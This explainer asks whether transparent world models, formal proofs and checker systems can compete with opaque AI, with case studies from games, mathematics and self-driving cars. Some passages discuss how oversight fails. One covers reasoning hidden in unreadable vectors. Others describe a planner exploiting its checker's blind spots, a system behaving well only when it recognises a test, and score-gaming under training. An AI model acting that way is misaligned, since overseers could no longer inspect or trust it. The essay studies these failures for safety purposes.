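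Developers could also move away from text to improve performance. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. The internal state of a typical 8-billion-weight model is a list of 4,096 numbers, which take up about 65,000 bits at the usual 16-bit precision. A model that passed this list directly to its next step could in principle keep thousands of times more information than one that passed only a token.

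In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tested a small model called Coconut, which feeds its internal state back in as input without turning it into words. On a logic test that required planning, it scored 97%, compared with 78% for written reasoning. On school mathematics it scored 34%, compared with 43%. Text has an advantage in mathematics because models can learn from millions of worked solutions written by people, and no such examples exist for reasoning in hidden vectors. If researchers find a way to train hidden reasoning without examples, developers could have to accept slower and less accurate models to keep the reasoning readable.

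## Can AI systems write the explicit models that people could not?

People wrote nearly all the explicit structure in classical computer vision by hand, and slowly. When an assumption turned out to be false, someone had to notice, think of a better one and program it. Language models can now write, test and rewrite code far faster than people, so the labour shortage that held back the old methods may not hold back new ones. This is probably the best reason to doubt that alignment will repeat the history of computer vision.

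### Safety methods that improve with computation

In *The Sweet Lesson* (2025), the alignment researcher Jesse Hoogland argues that if methods that exploit computation are most effective in the long run, as Sutton's essay claims, then "solutions to AI safety should scale with compute."

One of Hoogland's examples is prediction, where Scientist AI's estimates of harm should become more reliable with more computing time, so developers could strengthen the guardrail by running it longer. Another is explanation, where a sparse autoencoder first learns the features that matter most for reconstructing a network's signals, so more computation should explain the network more fully. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, want a search that ranks explanations by importance and works through as many as the available computation allows. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety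 in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that alignment needs more than one clever idea, and that researchers need productive ways to turn computation into honesty, monitoring and obedience to people's intentions.

Hoogland adds the condition that the result a method approaches with unlimited computation has to be safe, or more computation will only bring people closer to a bad outcome. Theorists should work out what that limit is, and experimenters should check whether the theory's assumptions hold in practice. For sparse autoencoders, nobody knows which behaviours depend on the part of the signal that remains unexplained. A reader's comment on the post describes how a method can go wrong as it scales. When developers train a model against a learned score, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers eventually falls.

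In the invented error curves for structured and learned vision methods, the structured method stopped improving because its assumption was partly false. An AI system that rewrites assumptions could lower the error level at which this happens, but it would need a test that reveals which assumption is wrong.

### Why Safeguarded AI dropped its machine-learning track

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has changed its plans because general AI models improved quickly. ARIA, a government research funder, gave the programme £59 million to put ideas like guaranteed safe AI into practice. The 2024 plan had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, specialised AI systems that would use those tools, and applications.

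In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explains that he would more likely than not have chosen no team. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the necessary skills would appear in general models "soon by default." ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

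The revised plan of May 2026 adds a political reason for changing course. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, which are systems that verify its actions before allowing them. Ammann, who has taken over as director, writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to Ammann's programme page, ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications but let existing projects finish.

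ARIA cancelled the training of specialised networks but spent more on modelling languages, specifications and proof checkers, so this was only partly another defeat for explicit structure. Sutton's lesson applies mainly to the learned part of the plan, because general models made specialised ones seem not worth building. The plan now relies on learned systems to write the explicit structure, whereas training VGGT-Ω relied on hand-written programs.

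Other parts of the change are less encouraging for structured methods. If no government or company insists on gatekeepers, even a technically sound one may go unused. The move towards software also postpones modelling the physical world, the hardest part of the original plan. Dalrymple's stated reason is that software gives faster feedback when time is short, not that physical models had failed. But the programme will now produce less evidence about whether AI can write trustworthy models of power grids or supply chains, though Ammann still lists these as later targets. For epidemics and the climate, where causes are uncertain, researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct, according to the plan.

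### Programs that predict games

Most of the evidence on whether AI can write world models comes from games. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, had a language model write a Python program that predicts what happens next, instead of making the predictions itself. The agent works in four steps:

1. It takes at least ten actions and records the results.
2. GPT-4 reads some of the records and writes a program that predicts the next state and the reward.
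3. Other software runs the program on every record, and GPT-4 repairs it using the cases it got wrong.
4. A planner searches the finished program for actions that lead to the goal.

Each repair produces a new program, so the software has to choose which program to repair next. It favours programs that already explain many of the records, but sometimes tries ones it has repaired less often, and it stops after 50 attempts. The program must also imply that the agent can reach its goal. An agent that has to open a door with a key might therefore wrongly guess that touching the key earns a reward, which sends it towards the key.

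WorldCoder handled small grid puzzles with no randomness or hidden information. One was Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Networks trained by reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn the two-box version, and WorldCoder needed far fewer.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended the idea to ten two-player games, including four they invented so that no existing code could help. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in English and five recorded games. The model wrote functions for the legal moves, their results and the scoring, and other software turned the recorded moves into tests of that code. A standard search algorithm then used the program to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move.

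In the five games without hidden information, the programs were accurate enough that the search played about as well with them as with the real rules. In nine of the ten games, the system beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves. Some of that lead came from the search, which Gemini didn't have, but the explicit model made the search possible.

Gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, shows how quickly the difficulty grew. After 500 calls to the language model, the program still got between a fifth and a quarter of the test transitions wrong. The game counts among the nine successes only because Gemini played it badly. Models from late 2026 are much better at programming and might model gin rummy correctly, but the game is still far simpler than a hospital or a road.

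### Thousands of lines for one Atari game

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, think that writing one large program is intractable even for Atari games. Their system combines hundreds of small programs, each of which covers one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies." A language model proposes the programs after seeing less than a minute of play. The system turns each program's prediction into probabilities and multiplies them:

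p(next) ∝ Π pᵢ(next)^θᵢ

Here θᵢ is the weight of program i. Training adjusts the weights to fit the recorded play and deletes programs whose weights are very low. Suppose one program gives the player an 80% chance of dying and a faulty one gives 20%. If both have a weight of 1, the combined estimate is 50%. If training lowers the faulty program's weight to 0.1, the estimate rises to 78%.

For Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a temple full of traps, the resulting model has more than 4,000 lines. WorldCoder's model of the same game has fewer than 100, and it lets the player fly and includes bullets that aren't in the game. The next table compares both systems with PPO, a standard way to train a network by trial and error without a world model. Scores in Pong range from −21 to 21, and a player scores in Montezuma's Revenge only by reaching a key.

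| Method | Steps in the game | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | Up to 3,000 | −12.3 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | Up to 3,000 | −17.0 | 0 |
| PPO | 100,000 | −21.0 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million | 17.0 | 0 |

In Pong, as in vision, the explicit model is ahead when experience is scarce, but the network overtakes it after more than a million steps and finishes far ahead. PoE-World's win over PPO in Montezuma's Revenge is less impressive than it looks, because PPO is poor at exploring. Go-Explore, a learned method designed for exploration, had scored tens of thousands of points in that game by 2021.

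PoE-World also needs a list of objects with their positions and speeds, rather than the raw screen image. The existing software for extracting these was unreliable, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two games and variations on them. Human labour was again the limit, this time in perception, where networks had long since replaced hand-written rules. A trained detector could do the job, but then a person reading the program would have to trust that whatever the network labelled a "skull" really was one.

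Newer systems divide the work in other ways. *Code World Model* (2026) has a coding agent keep track of the world in a program while a learned video model draws the pictures. This might stop the video model from forgetting what is out of view. People could read the stored state but would still have to check that the pictures matched it. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes training smaller language models to write game programs. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), describes learned world models as highly faithful but hard to verify, and programs as verifiable and reusable but tied to one environment.

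### A program that passed its test and still lost

An AI-written model can be short, readable and well tested and still lack a rule that matters. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) constructs an example with a small board game. In one version, a tie-break compares the players' remaining pieces when the game reaches its move limit. This rule decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones.

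A program without the tie-break scored 100% on a test of random games. It was also right about at least 98% of the positions the planner considered. Yet a player using it won only 40% of its games against an opponent with the true rules, when an even match would have given about 50%.

Aguilar Martín's formula for the expected harm is

harm = cost × (1 − r)^N

where the cost is how much the missing rule reduces the win rate, r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of test games. If r is 2.5%, a test of five games has an 88% chance of missing the rule. A hundred games reduce that to 8%. If r were one in a million, even 100,000 games would miss the rule about 90% of the time.

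Showing the language models more examples did not help. Models from the GPT-5 family correctly programmed the rules they had been told but never worked out the missing rule, even from examples chosen to illustrate it. Stronger models may do better. Changing the test did help, at least in one game that Aguilar Martín built for the purpose. A faulty program passed all 8,156 checks in that game and then lost every match, but replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a competent player exposed the fault.

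The small games with complete rules showed no such gap, so random testing is sometimes enough. But a capable AI does not act randomly. If its world model leaves out a danger, a planner may steer towards the situations where the model is wrong, because the model makes them look attractive. Testers would need to look for these situations deliberately.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

A proof avoids the sampling problem because it covers every case its statement describes. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Language models suit this work because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small program rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. WorldCoder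 uses the same loop, but its test is much less strict.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Earlier projects of this kind had taken experts years. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), the new proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. Only 11 months before Anthropic's report, Dalrymple had predicted that general models would soon acquire many of the skills his programme needed, and he was right about proofs for software.

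The properties are narrow. For example, one kind of proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An image decoder could pass and still turn every photograph black. The proof also depends on another forward model, a mathematical description of how the chip executes instructions. This model is unusually reliable because engineers design chips to match it, an advantage that models of pedestrians or economies don't have.

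### Seventeen million lines that nobody had read

Mathematics gives an even clearer example of a result that a machine can check but people can't yet follow. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, September 2026) announced that Claude had written a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has about 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's 1995 paper was 129 pages long, though it relied on a great deal of earlier work.

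Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician leading a five-year project to formalise the same theorem, ran the checks himself and confirmed the result. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" from it about the theorem, which almost all of them already believed. His project had also promised a document in which people could explore a modern version of the argument, and he doubted that Anthropic would write one.

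On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in the proof language Lean. Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that independently written checkers accepted them. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers they used come with proofs that those checkers cannot accept a false result.

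Even so, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody had yet understood the proof. Printed at 50 lines a page, it would fill 340,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to mathematicians helping to explain the proof's new ideas.

Some philosophers and mathematicians think the point of a proof is understanding. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman accepts results checked in Lean but calls this basically an appeal to authority, since he has not convinced himself by studying them. These are good reasons to also want an explanation, but they don't make the theorem any less certain. An engineer who needs to know that a program can't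 crash can rely on a proof that nobody has read.

Readability matters far more for the statement being proved than for the proof. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard examines 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a question from 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw that it passed the checker could easily have assumed so.

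The Riemann proof avoided this problem because experts had vetted the statement long before anyone could prove it. The statement takes only a few lines of Lean, and the communities used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Mathematical objects match their definitions perfectly, so nobody had to compare the statement with the world. If a world model were used to certify safety against catastrophe, every assumption the certificate relied on would need that comparison. AI systems can propose the assumptions and run many of the tests, but Lean can't check whether a variable called "injury" covers all the ways people get hurt.

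## Does a transparent system have to match the strongest opaque one?

People could check every variable in a world model and still be no safer if developers preferred stronger systems that nobody could read. Alignment researchers call this a worry about competitiveness.

### The competitiveness argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A transparent system costs more to build than the best opaque one, or can do less.
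2. Some developer with enough money will therefore build the opaque one.
3. The most capable systems can do the most harm.
4. Building the transparent system therefore leaves most of the danger in place.

Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, argues that AI may become more competent with time anyway, while alignment will probably remain a problem, so he looks for ways to reduce the alignment tax. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on the alignment tax describes two ways to do this: advancing algorithms that are already easy to align, and making existing algorithms easier to align. Transparent world models are an example of the first, and monitors for ordinary language models of the second. If transparent designs always fell far behind opaque ones, it would be better to work on monitors.

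Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether the process of producing the system can compete, and performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would satisfy the uses people have for advanced AI. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers fall short on training competitiveness because they need so much computation. BagNet is fairly easy to train but falls short on performance because it is less accurate than the network it is based on. A government could pay for an expensive training run, but money wouldn't help much if the finished system couldn't do the job.

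By Hubinger's definition, a transparent system only has to be good enough at what people want done, which is a lower standard than matching the strongest opaque system on every test. However, customers tend to want more once something better is available.

### Uses for a weaker system

The last step of the argument also assumes that a weaker system can't affect a stronger one. It might do so as a checker that approves or blocks the actions the stronger system proposes, as Scientist AI's guardrail is supposed to do. For this to work, judging a plan has to be easier than making it, and whatever makes the plan dangerous has to show up in the variables the checker uses. The stronger system must not learn to find bad plans that the checker approves. There also has to be something safe to do when the checker blocks a plan. A car can usually stop, but an AI system running a hospital may have no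 similarly safe option.

Shared blind spots can undo much of the benefit. Suppose a driving network proposes a dangerous path on one trip in 10,000, and a checker catches 99% of these paths. If their mistakes are unrelated, one trip in a million goes wrong. Now suppose that a tenth of the dangerous paths arise because the cameras missed something, and that the checker relies on the same cameras and can't catch any of those. The rate becomes

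0.0001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

or about one trip in 92,000. Improving the checker's success rate on the rest from 99% to 99.9% would lower this only to about one in 99,000.

Requiring transparency in a regulated use works only if a regulator can keep opaque systems out of the market and a transparent system is good enough for the job. Rudin's three rules for predicting re-arrest are plausibly good enough for theirs. But a ban on opaque systems protects people only where it applies. Banning opaque scores in American courts would not stop an opaque system from helping someone design a virus.

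A transparent system used as a scientific instrument doesn't need to compete, because nobody has to deploy it, but what people learn from it has to apply to stronger systems. BagNet's reliance on anglers' fingers was useful to know about because the fingers were in the ImageNet photographs, which other networks also learned from. A circuit found in a small sparse transformer is less certain to transfer, since a larger model could do the same task differently.

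If an agreement bound all developers, none would lose customers by accepting the alignment tax. The agreement would work only if every capable developer joined and inspectors could detect cheating. The size of the tax would still matter, because if the transparent design lagged by three years, everyone would have to hold back stronger systems for about that long. Ammann already considers a timely agreement of this kind less likely than before.

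### Two ways to build a self-driving car

Self-driving offers useful evidence because it relies on computer vision and its mistakes can kill people. Early systems used a modular stack with three main stages. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses a path for the car.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 20 metres behind a cyclist riding at 5. Perception records the cyclist's position and speed. Prediction might give a 90% chance that the cyclist continues straight and a 10% chance of a swerve around a parked van. At these speeds the car would reach the cyclist in four seconds, so the planner compares possible paths by adding up each one's penalties for collision risk, hard braking and crossing the centre line. After a crash, engineers could read the records to see whether perception missed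 the cyclist, the prediction was wrong or a penalty was too small.

The weakness is that someone has to choose the variables and penalties. A list with only position and speed leaves out whether the cyclist is looking over a shoulder, much as HOG discarded detail that would have separated buses from chairs. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Penalties are also hard to choose, because they set how much to inconvenience a passenger to give a cyclist more room. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company had used an explicit, modular approach because it was much easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult." Both remarks appear in the newsletter Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which also reports that Tesla replaced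 its old code with an end-to-end design around late 2023.

In the purest end-to-end design, one network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands. Many designs fall between this and a hand-written planner. *Motion Planning & End-to-End VLM-Based Driving* describes a progression from hand-written planners before 2018 to networks that imitate human drivers, then to modular networks trained as a whole, and finally to EMMA, a 2024 Waymo prototype that produces all its outputs as language tokens. Researchers still work on all of these. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network, and that they can keep separate modules and train them together.

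### What each company keeps readable

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system in its commercial cars, which has three learned parts. One quickly combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Another, based on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on an otherwise clear road. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car. The parts exchange lists of numbers that people can't read, but the system also describes objects and their attributes in a readable form and produces a readable map of the lanes. Waymo uses these readable outputs to check the car's decisions, run simulations and score the driving during training.

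According to Understanding AI, each readable object probably comes with a learned vector whose contents nobody chose, similar to a technique in an earlier Waymo paper. If so, an engineer can confirm that the system detected a pedestrian, but the car's reaction may depend on details without names. In Steerling-8B, information can likewise reach the output without passing through a named concept.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that checks each proposed path against traffic laws and hard physical limits before the car follows it. Waymo hasn't published the formulas, but such a check could use stopping distance. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs v²/2a metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. A path that keeps up this speed until the car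 is 20 metres behind a stopped lorry would fail the check, regardless of which network proposed it. However, the check works only if the lorry has been detected, and Waymo describes the layer itself as AI-based, so it involves more than readable rules.

The same post praises large models for letting data, "rather than brittle human priors," determine what is relevant. Waymo has thus largely accepted Sutton's lesson for proposing paths, but it still checks those paths against explicit limits. It also treats detailed maps as a prior that the car can rely on when visibility is poor.

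Tesla relies on cameras and a single network. In an October 2025 talk, Elluswamy said this network could also produce outputs that people can read, such as a 3D map of occupied space or an explanation in words. These help with debugging, but even an accurate output may not be what the car used to decide, just as a robot never saw the depth maps from VGGT-Ω. Wayve, a British company, also describes a single network for the whole task, but its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and Understanding AI could find no details about it. According to the newsletter, both sides exaggerate their differences. A reader commented there that Comma.ai, which sells driver-assistance kits, has a simpler arrangement in which a network trained end to end proposes the driving and a small separate processor checks its commands.

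Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says the company tried pure end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety standard at its scale. This is the most relevant test anyone has described, but neither the post nor the interview gives figures for it. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) also notes that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour Waymo. Tesla and Wayve expect simpler designs to win as they scale, for the reasons Sutton gives.

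### Crash records

Waymo, the company that keeps the most readable structure, also has by far the longest driverless record. Waymo (2026) reports that in 270 million miles driven through the end of June, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury. The company calculated these figures itself, but it publishes its data and methods. In February, before Waymo released these figures, the transport researcher David Zipper wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than a human-driven one (reported in Fortune, 2026).

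Tesla's record is much shorter. In July 2026 it claimed more than 380,000 miles without a safety monitor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). But in federal filings, Motorhead (2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*), a critic of the company, counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July and 24 by the end of September, in nearly two million miles. That is about one crash per 80,000 miles, compared with the one per 57,000 that Fortune (2026) calculated for the robotaxi service up to mid-January. At least one of the driverless crashes put someone in hospital.

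Two million miles is too few to rank the companies. Waymo's percentages imply about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.8 for human drivers. A fleet as safe as Waymo's should have one or two injury crashes in two million miles, but could easily have none or three by chance. The total of 24 can't be compared with these rates, because the federal filings include crashes in which nobody was hurt.

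Even with more miles, a comparison would not isolate the design, because so much else differs:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Detailed maps | Yes | Tesla says it doesn't need them |
| Driverless miles per week | 3.9 million (average, April to June 2026) | 558,000 (best week up to mid-October 2026) |
| Crashes with a remote human driving | None reported | 5 |

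The mileage figures come from *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), and the remote-driving count comes from Motorhead. The companies also operate in different cities, and Waymo started many years earlier. If Waymo's cars are safer, lidar could explain the difference as easily as readable objects could. A fair test would put both designs in the same cars on the same streets.

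### What regulators have acted on

Waymo's cars have a low crash rate but have failed repeatedly in particular situations. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in 11 more incidents with closed freeway lanes, in which nobody was hurt. California then barred them from all its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

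Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide while it looked for a better remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the resulting recall of 4,488 vehicles and a second recall for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had already corrected the software for hand signals. As recently as August, its post on AI lessons had given police hand signals as an example of what its vision-language model helps the car understand.

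The safety agency NHTSA is also examining whether a 2025 software fix stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's mileage also grew quickly over that period, so the rate per mile may have fallen. But readable objects evidently didn't make the problem easy to eliminate. A rule against passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed lane is simple to write, but it only helps if the car recognises that the bus has stopped for children or that a row of cones closes the lane, and that recognition depends on learned perception.

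Tesla faces similar questions. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.88 million cars whose driver-assistance software had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes (Sina, *288万辆特斯拉被调查*, 2026). Federal filings record further deaths, but redactions limit what the public can learn from them (Hill and Parkinson, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). In those cases, a human was responsible for supervising the car. For the driverless fleet, NHTSA has opened a review of a petition supported by three videos (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The agency is also auditing how Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

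None of these actions requires a company to use a readable design. Regulators mostly responded to what the cars did, and Waymo can return to California's freeways by showing that its cars handle construction zones safely. But California's ban shows that a regulator can keep the industry leader out of a valuable market after incidents that injured nobody. Regulators could use the same power to demand readable parts, but so far companies have kept such parts mostly because they find them useful for testing.

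### How alignment differs from vision

Vision benchmarks scored systems on their average accuracy, but the worst risks from AI come from rare failures. This favours explicit structure, because testing reveals little about very rare events. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does better, its operator would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, since a fleet that was no better would get that far only about 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Waymo has driven nearly that far, but nobody can run a comparable number of trials of an AI system that might cause a catastrophe, so developers would have to rely more on inspection and proof.

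However, nobody has a formula for human values comparable to the scanner's physics, and Tesla found none even for how to drive. A written account of what people want would be more like the smoothness penalty, which was readable but partly false, than like the Fourier transform. Explicit structure should therefore last longer in the parts of alignment where people do have reliable rules, such as which DNA sequences a machine may produce.

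Errors in a world model are also harder to see than errors in an image. A program can compare a reconstructed image with the scanner's data in a fraction of a second, and anyone can notice that a denoised face has lost its pores. But if a world model predicts that a new policy will be harmless over ten years, nobody can fully check that prediction until the ten years have passed. This weakens the case for trusting a transparent model's guarantees, but it doesn't favour an opaque model, which could contain the same error where a reader would be less likely to find it.

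An AI system that plans can seek out its checker's mistakes, as Aguilar Martín's board games suggest, whereas photographs don't adapt to the program that interprets them. This problem becomes more serious as the planner gets stronger relative to its checker, which is a reason against relying on a much weaker transparent system. It also makes transparency in the planner itself more valuable, because a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test.

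Mistakes in vision research were also easy to correct. A team could retrain a classifier that mislabelled a cat, and Waymo could take every car off the freeway after 11 incidents. People might not be able to correct the mistakes of a sufficiently capable AI system, which is a good reason to accept a larger alignment tax than vision researchers would have. But most of the people at risk are not the developers who would bear the tax, so developers may not accept it unless someone else makes them.
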